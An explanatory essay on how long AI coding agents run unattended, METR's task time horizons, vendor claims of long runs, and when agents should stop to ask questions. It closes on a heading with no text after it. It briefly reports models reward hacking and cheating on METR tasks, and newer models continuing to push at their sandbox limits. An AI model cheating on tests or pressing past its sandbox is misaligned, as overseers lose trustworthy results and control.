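# How long AI agents run unattended, and whether longer will stay better

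## What is being timed when an agent is said to work for hours

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Given a request, such as fixing a bug in a program, the model reads the relevant files, runs some code, looks at the result and chooses a next step, repeating this until something stops it. A chatbot usually answers a message in seconds, but an agent may work for minutes or many hours. People who build, sell or write about agents often compare them by how long they work before a person has to step in. The usual assumption is that a longer run means a better agent. *The Fallacy of the 16-hour Agent*, an item in Every's newsletter (May 2026), advised readers to find the longest time they had trusted an agent to run on autopilot and then extend it, but also to ask what guardrails and verified accuracy the run had.

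### How a turn ends

A turn is one stretch of agent work, from a person's message until the agent stops or the person interrupts. The agent may complete the job and report back. It may fail because the program crashes, it uses up its computing budget, or it tries the same repair repeatedly and gives up. It may stop to ask a clarifying question, such as which of two customer lists to use. It may wait for approval, since many products make an agent get permission before it deletes files or sends a message. The person may also interrupt, perhaps because the agent has gone off track, meaning it is working towards something the person did not want or would not have allowed.

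The length of a turn does not show how well the agent worked. An agent that works for four hours may deliver a sound program, or it may spend that time on the wrong program until its owner notices. One that stops after five minutes may have broken down, or it may have finished a task that took an older model an hour.

Unattended run time is the clock time an agent works between one human input and the next, whatever ends the run. It depends on the product as well as the model. In April 2026 OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, a command that lets it keep pursuing an objective past the point where a turn would ordinarily end, and Anthropic added a similar command to its coding agent, Claude Code, in May, as Every reported. With such a command, the same model can run much longer on the same job.

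### Three quantities in the same unit

Besides unattended run time, two other quantities are commonly stated in hours. Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Total agent hours are the combined working time of all agents on the job when several work in parallel.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A firm wants to move its monthly reports from one database to another, which would take a skilled programmer eight hours. At nine o'clock a manager gives the job to a system that divides it among four agents. They work in parallel without human input and finish at ten. The unattended run lasted one hour, the agents worked four hours in total, and the job would have taken a person eight, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of those numbers.

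Other ways of organising the job change some of the numbers and leave others alone:

| Arrangement | Unattended run time | Total agent hours | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents in parallel | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| One agent, start to finish | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| One agent that stops after an hour to ask a question | 1 hour, then 3 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
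| One agent with a model twice as fast | 2 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |

The single slow agent has the longest unattended run in the table, but the firm waits four hours for its reports, compared with one hour when four agents work in parallel. The agent with the faster model does the same work in half the time, so it would rank lower by run length. The longest run of the agent that asked a question is an hour shorter than that of the agent that didn't ask, but the firm may prefer the shorter run if the question was about which currency the reports should use.

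Human working time stays at eight hours throughout because it is a property of the task, though defining a single task takes care. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains how it does this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its measurements. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By a long task, METR means one that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem. If the firm's reports fall neatly into four independent piles, the job is therefore closer to four two-hour tasks than to one eight-hour task.

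### METR's task time horizon

The best-known hour figures for agents come from METR, and they measure how long tasks take human experts. A task time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

METR uses self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. It pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. A review of the original study on the blog emptysqua.re adds that the testers earned extra for speed or success and failed if they had not finished after eight hours. METR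 defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then turns the model into an agent by connecting it to software that gives it tools, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Afterward, reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, and rescore runs where necessary.

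The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

predicted success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where METR's software chooses *a* and *b* to match the agent's results as well as possible. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. The steepness *b* alone settles how far apart the two lie: the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon. With *b* equal to 1 the ratio is exactly four, and a flatter curve makes it larger.

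"Half the time" describes an average across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to the odds of success on a particular two-hour job, because much depends on the kind of job.

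The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and METR says on the same page that it does not mean the length of time agents can act autonomously. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish the agents' own working times because these vary greatly with the set-up and the company running the model. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of the original study's main authors similarly describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent could therefore have a 16-hour horizon without ever working for more than three or four hours at a stretch.

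### The latest figures

In its first results, in March 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. By January 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about four hours and 49 minutes, and that month METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks to keep up. The estimate for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she had called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

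She also did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long those tasks take humans. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted her colleague David Rein on the same result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. METR noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The chart that circulated online showed the model's horizon at 50% success. Every pointed out that its horizon at 80% success was a little over three hours, roughly a fifth as long. Both numbers come from the same curve,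 but the lower one is surely more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a day's work.

A month later METR could not give a dependable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert lists the results under three scoring rules: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

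METR reported its newest measurements on November 20, using a new suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate for the working-week figure, a large omission in light of Mythos Preview. The human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates.

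METR added some tasks that require judgment and aren't scored automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How much weight the figures bear

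The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28 to 47% once the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

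Multiplying a task's human time by ten does not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead fitted a curve that could bend, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. On that curve, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

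Time-horizon estimates are weakest at high success rates. The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot follow the easy and hard tasks separately, and a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges in its January note. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with almost none of them faulty. Nobody has such a collection, yet some work is worth handing over only if the success rate is 98% or more.

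Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know little of the project. For visual computer use, such as clicking through programs on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compared the chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is Naam's, and the extrapolated figures are not METR's published results, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

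The horizon is also limited as a guide to unattended work because METR writes its tasks to have complete instructions, and as of January none in the suite involved a back-and-forth with a person. An agent had little reason to ask what the user wanted, and nobody to ask. The horizon therefore measures how hard a fully described job an agent can complete, but not whether the agent would notice that a description had left something out, or what it would do then.

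When most agent runs broke down early, a long unattended run was evidence of reliability. If breakdowns are now rare, a long run may also mean the agent has gone far in the wrong direction, and an agent that stops to ask may be more useful than one that carries on. The question is whether longer runs still indicate better agents, whether that relation is about to reverse, or whether run time was never a good measure.

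## The case for longer unattended runs

The people most convinced that a longer run means a better agent tend to build coding agents or use them every day. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Bill Chen, an engineer who tests OpenAI's models, called the length of task that a system can complete autonomously and coherently a "very good indicator of how intelligent and how general a system is". Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a post on OpenAI's developer site, wrote that coding with agents is "increasingly about time horizon". Choi supported this with METR's chart, although METR measures the difficulty of tasks and the 25-hour run in the post is clock time. Both Chen and Choi were talking about runs that produce something, and all the arguments below are about such runs too.

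### Staying on the job was the hard part

Early agents rarely worked for long before something went wrong. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic staff, recalled in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that early versions of Claude Code struggled with simple command-line work. Runs later grew from about 20 minutes to days. They described three common breakdowns. The model loses track of what it is doing as the conversation fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It attempts too much and runs out of context with features half built. It also accepts its own unfinished work, such as a button that does nothing.

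An agent with these faults would seldom work productively for a whole afternoon, so one that did had probably overcome them. Suppose that in each hour it is still running, a weak agent has a 30% chance of failing and a strong agent has a 5% chance. The weak agent then has about an 8% chance of lasting seven hours, and the strong one about 70%, so a seven-hour run would be strong evidence that the agent was the better one. The inference depends on the gap between the two failure rates, and in 2025 developers had good reason to think that gap was large.

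Several announcements in 2025 presented longer runs as progress. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, had Claude Opus 4 code for nearly seven hours in May, and Rakuten's AI manager, Yusuke Kaji, called the run "a huge leap in AI capabilities" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) described hours of sustained work as a requirement for agents, one that many earlier models could not meet. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) called sustained work a "foundational capability" on the way to more reliable AI. OpenAI had trained that model to condense its history whenever the context window filled up, so that it could continue the same task.

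Anthropic (2025) found the same trend in 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff, comparing February 2025 with August. The longest chain of actions that the agent took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, where an action is a step such as editing a file or running a command. Human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The estimated difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so the agent was probably not just taking more steps to do the same jobs. These figures are old, from when Claude Opus 4 was among the most capable models available, and 21 actions may take only minutes. More than half of the Anthropic staff surveyed that August said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

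### Human attention as the scarce resource

Long runs also have practical value. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced roughly 1,500 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) in five months. Lopopolo called human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

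The longer each agent runs, the more agents one engineer can keep busy. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to read an agent's report and give it new work. The engineer can keep four agents busy if each runs for 30 minutes, and 37 if each runs for six hours. Users of coding agents describe this on a smaller scale. Kaji said that a Rakuten engineer could have five tasks in progress by giving four to Claude Code. In *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, a February 2026 post by the company behind the Cursor code editor, one customer described running five agents in parallel. Another started a 52-hour task and came back to a pull request of 151,000 lines.

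But nobody can review 151,000 lines in ten minutes, and the arithmetic holds only if each run needs the same attention however much the agent produces. As the OpenAI team's output grew, the engineers' capacity to check it became the bottleneck, and they handed almost all reviewing to other agents. They also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated much of that work. Lopopolo defended accepting changes with few checks by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but added that this would be irresponsible for a team with low output. Longer runs save attention if machines can do most of the checking or if mistakes are easy to undo.

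### Work that resists division

Some jobs take a long time because each step depends on the result of the one before. Long tasks in METR's sense are like this, and so is the work OpenAI designed its goal command for. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the example of a slow online checkout. The user wants 95% of requests to finish within 120 milliseconds, with every correctness test still passing. The agent measures the delay, finds a slow part, changes it and measures again. If the delay falls from 180 milliseconds to 135, the agent carries on. A second agent could not start the fifth step until the first had seen the result of the fourth, and a person consulted after every step would have little to add beyond telling the agent to continue.

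Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, reported that Codex worked for seven hours and went through more than 200 rounds of work on the tests to produce a change of only about 500 lines. A Cursor customer gave the same bug to an ordinary agent and a long-running one. The ordinary agent fixed it quickly, while the long-running one went on to find unusual cases, repair similar faults elsewhere and write tests. This is one customer's account in the company's own publicity, but both agents used the same model.

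The goal commands make this kind of persistence a product feature. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, OpenAI first released its version in April and made it generally available on May 21, 2026. In a notice reproduced by gihyo.jp (2026), the company promised that Codex would keep working until it reached a milestone, "even across hours or days". Codex checks at the end of each turn whether the goal is met. If it is not, Codex starts another turn, unless the user has sent a message or the budget has run out. Codex does not treat the goal as met just because the budget has run out.

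In Claude Code, a separate, smaller model judges whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic's documentation, this model reads the conversation after each turn and returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude Code starts another turn and passes on the reason as guidance. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that a stated goal keeps the agent from deciding for itself what is "good enough" and stopping early. The checking model relies on the agent's output and does not open files or run tests itself, so the user has to choose a condition that the output can demonstrate, such as a passing test. Vaughan warned that the longer an agent runs unsupervised, the harder it is to verify what it did.

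In the most famous long run of 2026, Cursor's agents spent about a week building a web browser in January. The company split the project into many pieces, and one of its engineers told the independent researcher Simon Willison that around 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak. The run is therefore little evidence of how long any one agent can pursue a single line of work, which makes it weaker support for this argument than it first appears.

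### Questions settled before the start

Developers of long-running agents acknowledge that an agent that never asks questions may build the wrong thing. Cursor warned that on a large task, a slightly wrong assumption can make the whole solution incorrect by the end. Its long-running agents therefore propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they begin.

Choi wrote four text files for the agent to consult throughout the run. One froze the specification so that the agent would not "build something impressive but wrong". In another, Choi divided the job into milestones, listed commands for checking each one, and told the agent to fix any failure before moving on. The other two contained working instructions and a log of decisions, progress and known faults. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that people with only a rough idea of what they want ask Codex to interview them before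 it writes any code.

Once the plan is agreed, the agent should keep working. Morph's *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)* reproduces an instruction file that tells Codex to go straight to the next milestone "without asking for next steps". On this view, a question in the middle of a run means either that the planning was poor or that the agent is handing back work it could have done. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's account of its January experiments, Lin faults Claude Opus 4.5 for tending to stop early and take shortcuts, and reports that GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer and followed instructions more closely.

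Heavy users report that planning lengthens runs. In *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, jhneves described an uninterrupted run of 42 hours and 17 minutes on a large restructuring of a program, with strong tests and a detailed plan already in place. kau.sh reports that written plans let agents run successfully for much longer, though the longest run there was about an hour.

However, a plan can only settle questions that somebody thought of. Cursor had an agent write code to control network access for programs running in isolation. The 10,000 lines it wrote had few problems under a large set of tests, but people still had to make further changes, mostly for things they had left out of the original request. Adding more detail at the start can also cause problems. Prabaker and Wilson said that an earlier Anthropic set-up could list hundreds of features in advance, which forced later sessions to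 carry out mistaken design decisions. In their newer design, the planner describes the product broadly, and a building agent and a checking agent agree on the tests for each feature as they reach it. Questions still come up during the run, but another agent answers them.

Planning everything beforehand is also somewhat at odds with the claim that long runs suit work whose next step nobody can foresee. OpenAI's guide to goals, a command for longer runs, addresses this by having the user specify the outcome and the evidence for it but leave the steps open. It also advises users to state when the agent should stop and report that it is blocked.

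### What the companies announced, and what they checked

The announcements differ widely in what they report besides hours. The 30-hour figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which said only that the model had kept its focus on "complex, multi-step tasks". Fortune (2025) added that the model had built an entire software application. Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reported runs of more than seven hours that ended in a "successful implementation", but it didn't name any of the tasks. Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* gave more detail on the Rakuten run, and Vaughan's *The Overnight Agent* (2026) described a later run at the software company Checkly.

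| Reported | Source and agent | Length | Work | Check reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 at Rakuten | 7 hours | New function in vLLM, a large software library | 99.9% numerical accuracy against a reference method |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5-Codex | Over 7 hours | Unnamed | Agent fixed failing tests |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | Unnamed | None |
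| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | Unnamed | Agent fixed failing tests |
| December 2025 | Nicholson, Codex | About 12 hours | Rewrite of a programming tool in another language | Target of full compatibility, no result given |
| January 2026 | Lin, GPT-5.2 | About a week | Web browser | Screenshot and public code |
| February 2026 | Cursor, various models | 25 to 36 hours | Chat platform, mobile app, login system | Pull requests accepted about as often as other agents' |
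| February 2026 | Choi, GPT-5.3-Codex | About 25 hours | Design tool | Tests at each milestone; "not perfect or production-ready" |
| September 2026 | Vaughan, Claude Code at Checkly | Overnight | Rewrite of a service handling 92 million messages a day | Release in stages with no production incident |

Run lengths have not risen steadily, and the most thoroughly tested result came from a one-night run, not the longest one. In that run, Checkly's agent wrote 13,000 lines of code. The company released the new service to free accounts, then to paying customers and finally to large businesses, which is a much harder test than checks the agent runs on its own work.

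Cursor's browser is at the other extreme. The company's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works", but the blogger behind emsh.cat checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. The Cursor engineer replied on Hacker News that the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and that he had since published a version that fixed the build problems. He later told Willison that the company had never meant the browser to be usable. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the blogger, infuriated by the hype around Cursor's project, then spent three days steering a single Codex agent and got a browser in 20,000 lines of code, which Willison tried and found to work.

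A run described as autonomous may still have involved human help. In its launch announcement for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic described the Rakuten run as independent, but in a later case study the engineer in charge recalled giving "occasional guidance". If he gave it during the seven hours, the longest unattended stretch was shorter than that. Cursor reported acceptance rates across many runs, but nobody else in the table said how many equally long runs had failed.

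Prabaker and Wilson came closest to a direct comparison. They asked the same model to build a tool for making retro games, once working alone and once with a planner and a separate checking agent. Working alone, the agent produced something that looked finished, but the arrow keys did nothing when a person tried to play. The run with the planner and checking agent took about six hours, cost around $200, and produced a game that worked. The checking agent had opened the game and tried to play it, which probably mattered more than the extra time.

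Supporters of long runs can reply that they always meant duration to be judged alongside results, and much of what they wrote supports this. Choi judged the design tool by whether it followed the instructions and worked. When OpenAI announced its 24-hour figure, it also told developers that reviewing an agent's work becomes more important as tasks get longer. Kaji said that Rakuten judges success by how quickly it delivers value to customers, and Every told readers to ask about verified accuracy as well as hours. The reply is fair to the detailed reports but weaker for the 24- and 30-hour figures, because The Decoder noted that OpenAI had shared no details of its workloads, and Anthropic named neither a task nor a check in its announcement.

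## The case that the measure will reverse

Those who expect the measure to reverse argue that once agents rarely break down, knowing when to ask a question is a large part of what makes one agent better than another. Because every question ends a run, run length would then favour agents that carry on when they should have stopped, whereas it used to favour reliable ones. Defenders of long runs tend to treat a question in the middle of a job as a fault.

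Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, though several writers have made parts of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and other agents, calls the length of a turn "an imperfect proxy for autonomy" and notes that stopping to ask a question "is itself a form of agency". *The Hardest Thing to Teach an Autonomous Agent*, an essay, describes the ability to refuse, defer or halt as "the most underrated dimension of autonomy". A blog post, *Autonomy is overrated good interruption is underrated*, points out that a boast of thirty minutes' unattended work does not show whether the agent kept to the real goal or knew when to ask for help. In Huxiu's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), Chi Jianqiang recalls that people used to admire a task that was still running after more than a day, but has come to doubt this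 because a longer run gives an agent more chances to drift from its goal. These are reasons to distrust a long run, but concluding that a short run will become the better sign takes several more steps.

### The steps of the argument

1. When agents broke down often, breakdowns ended most runs. The agents with the longest runs were usually the ones that broke down least.
2. As breakdowns become rare, most runs end for other reasons: the agent finishes, it asks something, or the person interrupts.
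3. An agent that seldom breaks down can get much further on a wrong assumption before anything stops it, so a wrong assumption costs more.
4. A question costs about as much as it did before.
5. More questions are therefore worth asking. Among agents that are equally reliable, the better ones will ask more, and their runs will be shorter.

The first step is simply the case for long runs, which the argument accepts as true of the past.

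Readers could draw two different conclusions from these steps. One is that average run time will fall. The other is that among agents that rarely fail, working on the same jobs, a shorter run will indicate the better agent. Either could be true without the other. Average run time could fall just because models get faster or split their work among helpers, in which case a short run would not be evidence of good judgment. Average run time could also rise while the second conclusion held. Suppose agents averaged 20 minutes last year, and people have since given them much larger jobs. The best agent now averages an hour because it asks when it should, and a rival that never asks averages five hours. Both averages are higher than last year's, but the agent with the shorter runs is still the better choice.

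So neither a rising nor a falling trend in run time settles the claim about comparisons. Anyone choosing between two agents needs to know whether that claim is true, and most of the argument below concerns it.

### A model with two ways to stop

A small model with invented numbers shows how the meaning of run time could change. Suppose a run ends only when the agent fails, at a rate of *f* times per hour, or asks a question, at a rate of *q* times per hour, and both rates stay constant throughout the run. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* offers a reason to assume a constant failure rate: a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and a longer task has more steps.

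Under these assumptions, the chance that a run is still going after *t* hours is e^(−(f + q)t). Summing that chance over all values of *t* gives the average length:

mean run = 1 / (f + q)

The share of runs that end in failure is f / (f + q).

When *f* is small, it nearly equals the chance of failing in the next hour, so 0.05 means about 5%. At a rate of 4, an agent restarted after every breakdown would break down four times an hour on average, and would have about a 2% chance of getting through a whole hour without a breakdown.

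| Failures per hour (*f*) | Questions per hour (*q*) | Mean run | Share of runs ending in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 13 minutes | 89% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 24 minutes | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 109 minutes | 9% |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 114 minutes | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 57 minutes | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 hours | 100% |

For an agent that fails four times an hour, halving the failure rate nearly doubles the mean run, from 13 minutes to 24, while never asking anything would lengthen it only to 15. At 0.05 failures per hour, how often the agent asks matters far more. Halving the failure rate adds five minutes to a mean run of 109, but asking twice as often cuts the run to 57 minutes, and never asking extends it to 20 hours. Run time mostly reflects reliability when the failure rate *f* is higher than the asking rate *q*, and mostly reflects how often the agent asks when *f*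 is lower.

The 20-hour figure exaggerates the effect because real jobs end. If a job needs *T* hours of work, the first stretch averages (1 − e^(−(f + q)T)) / (f + q) hours. On a two-hour job, with *f* at 0.05, that is 114 minutes for an agent that never asks, 73 minutes at half a question per hour and 50 minutes at one question per hour. On a half-hour job, the averages are 30, 26 and 23 minutes, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. If a reversal happens, it should be visible mainly on long jobs.

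How often an agent asks questions is also partly a product decision. In *Wish Cursor would ask more questions back*, a thread on the Cursor forum, one person replied that models vary a lot in how readily they ask, and that Cursor designs its cloud agents to need as little input as possible. The same model could therefore have a high *q* in one product and a low *q* in another.

The model shows only that run time stops being a measure of reliability once failures are rare. It doesn't show that asking questions is good, and a short run becomes a good sign only if the questions that shorten it are worth asking.

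### What breakdowns used to prevent

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a quarterly report that spends 30 actions building a table before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have avoided the wasted work.

An unreliable agent might have failed before reaching 30 actions. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour job on a wrong assumption and nobody checks on it. An unreliable agent, with four failures per hour, works in the wrong direction for an average of 15 minutes before it breaks down. A reliable one, with 0.05 failures per hour, does so for an average of 6.6 hours. The breakdown brings a person back to the work, which gives them a chance to notice the mistake. The unreliable agent still isn't preferable, because it would almost never finish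 an eight-hour job even with perfect instructions, but the reliable agent needs some other way of catching wrong assumptions.

OpenAI described a change of this kind in its own models in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It wrote that earlier models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they work. A newer model, trained for long tasks, often kept trying. OpenAI gave no counts for either behavior.

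Persistence can also be a problem when the agent has understood the request. *Stop Digging*, an essay on coding with AI models, imagines someone who starts on one feature and realises halfway through that another should have come first. A person can abandon the first and build the second, but the models the essay describes would keep trying to finish the original task. The essay calls this partly desirable, because users have more control over a model that does what they ask than over one that does what it thinks they want. The agent could preserve that control by pointing out the problem and asking the user what to do.

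The time at which the answer arrives matters too. Gulati and colleagues express this with a simple bound. Let *C* be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Then

value of the answer now ≤ value of the answer at the start × (1 − C)

If 60% of the work already rests on the wrong kind of quarter, the answer can be worth at most 40% of its original value. The researchers expected *C* to rise quickly when the goal is unclear, because the goal shapes nearly everything that follows, and more slowly when the agent lacks only a data source, which affects just the steps that use it. In their experiments, answers about the goal did lose nearly all their value after the first tenth of a run. The bound assumes that nobody can undo finished work, which is too strict for much of programming, where people can restore earlier code but cannot recover the time.

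If the best questions come early, whether the measure reverses depends on which statistic people use. Suppose a job takes six hours. An agent that never asks has one run of six hours. An agent that asks a good question after five minutes and then finishes has one run of five minutes and another of five hours and 55 minutes. Its average run is half as long, but its longest run is almost the same. Companies usually announce their longest runs, so the figures they publish would barely change. Developers of long-running agents can therefore agree with much of the argument and still want long runs. Cursor, for example, asks its users to approve a plan before the work begins, which puts the questions where they shorten the longest run least.

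### When a question is worth its cost

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents handle missing instructions, states the general rule that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and otherwise carry on. The idea comes from decision theory, where the value of information is how much learning a fact before acting improves the expected outcome.

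Suppose an agent can either guess or ask. Let *p* be the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of the question. Guessing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Asking costs *c* and, if the person gives the right answer in time, removes the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L > c

In an invented example, a question takes three minutes from someone whose time costs $80 an hour, so *c* is $4. A $400 loss then equals five hours of that person's time.

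| Situation | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *c* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short job, rough guess | 0.3 | $5 | $1.50 | $4 | Guess |
| Long job, good guess | 0.1 | $400 | $40 | $4 | Ask |
| Long job, excellent guess | 0.005 | $400 | $2 | $4 | Guess |

The agent on the short job is wrong three times as often as the one with a good guess on the long job, but only the agent on the long job should ask, because its loss from an error is 80 times as large. If its chance of error then falls by another factor of 20 and the loss stays at $400, the question is no longer worth asking. The loss would have to be more than $800 to justify asking.

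The argument for reversal therefore holds only if the loss from a wrong assumption grows faster than the chance of making one falls. Neither longer runs nor greater reliability is enough on its own. The break-even chance of error is *c* / *L*, the cost of asking divided by the loss from a wrong assumption. If asking costs $4, that is 80% when $5 is at stake and 1% when $400 is at stake, so an agent on the long job should ask unless it is at least 99% sure.

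The rule also clarifies what people disagree about. When Lopopolo defended accepting changes with few checks because corrections take little effort, he was in effect arguing that *L* is small. *Most AI agent ideas are cron jobs in disguise*, from the technical training company KodeKloud, similarly makes an agent's autonomy depend on how serious a mistake would be. A team that can discard a bad change in five minutes has little reason to want its agents to ask questions, however reliable they become.

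Others think *c* is larger than it looks. Pu and colleagues list three parts: the interruption to the person, the delay while the work waits, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, argues that a yes-or-no question can delay work by a day if the person is in a meeting or another time zone. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026). If an overnight delay raised the cost of a question from $4 to $50, the agent facing an expected loss of $40 from guessing should guess after all.

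The fourth step of the argument has a weakness. People leave agents alone for long periods when they are busy or asleep, so questions may cause longer delays on the same jobs where wrong assumptions do more damage. An agent can reduce the delay by working on other parts of the job while it waits, but then the question no longer ends the run, and run time will not show that the agent asked.

*Clarification Budgets* (2026) describes one agent whose users abandon it because it asks four follow-up questions before doing anything, and another that never asks, so its users have to redo its work. The article traces both faults to the same missing setting, which would specify how burdensome a question is compared with a wrong answer.

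An agent can also ask the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. Imagine two agents that each fail 0.05 times per hour and ask one question per hour, so both have a mean run of 57 minutes. On a job with eight hours of work, each asks about eight questions, at a total cost of $32. If the first agent asks about guesses with a 10% chance of being wrong and $400 at stake, it avoids an expected loss of $320. If the second asks about guesses with the same stakes but only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, it avoids an expected loss of $16, half of what its questions cost. A short run can indicate the better agent only if agents that ask more also tend to ask about the right things.

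### Whether better models will need to ask

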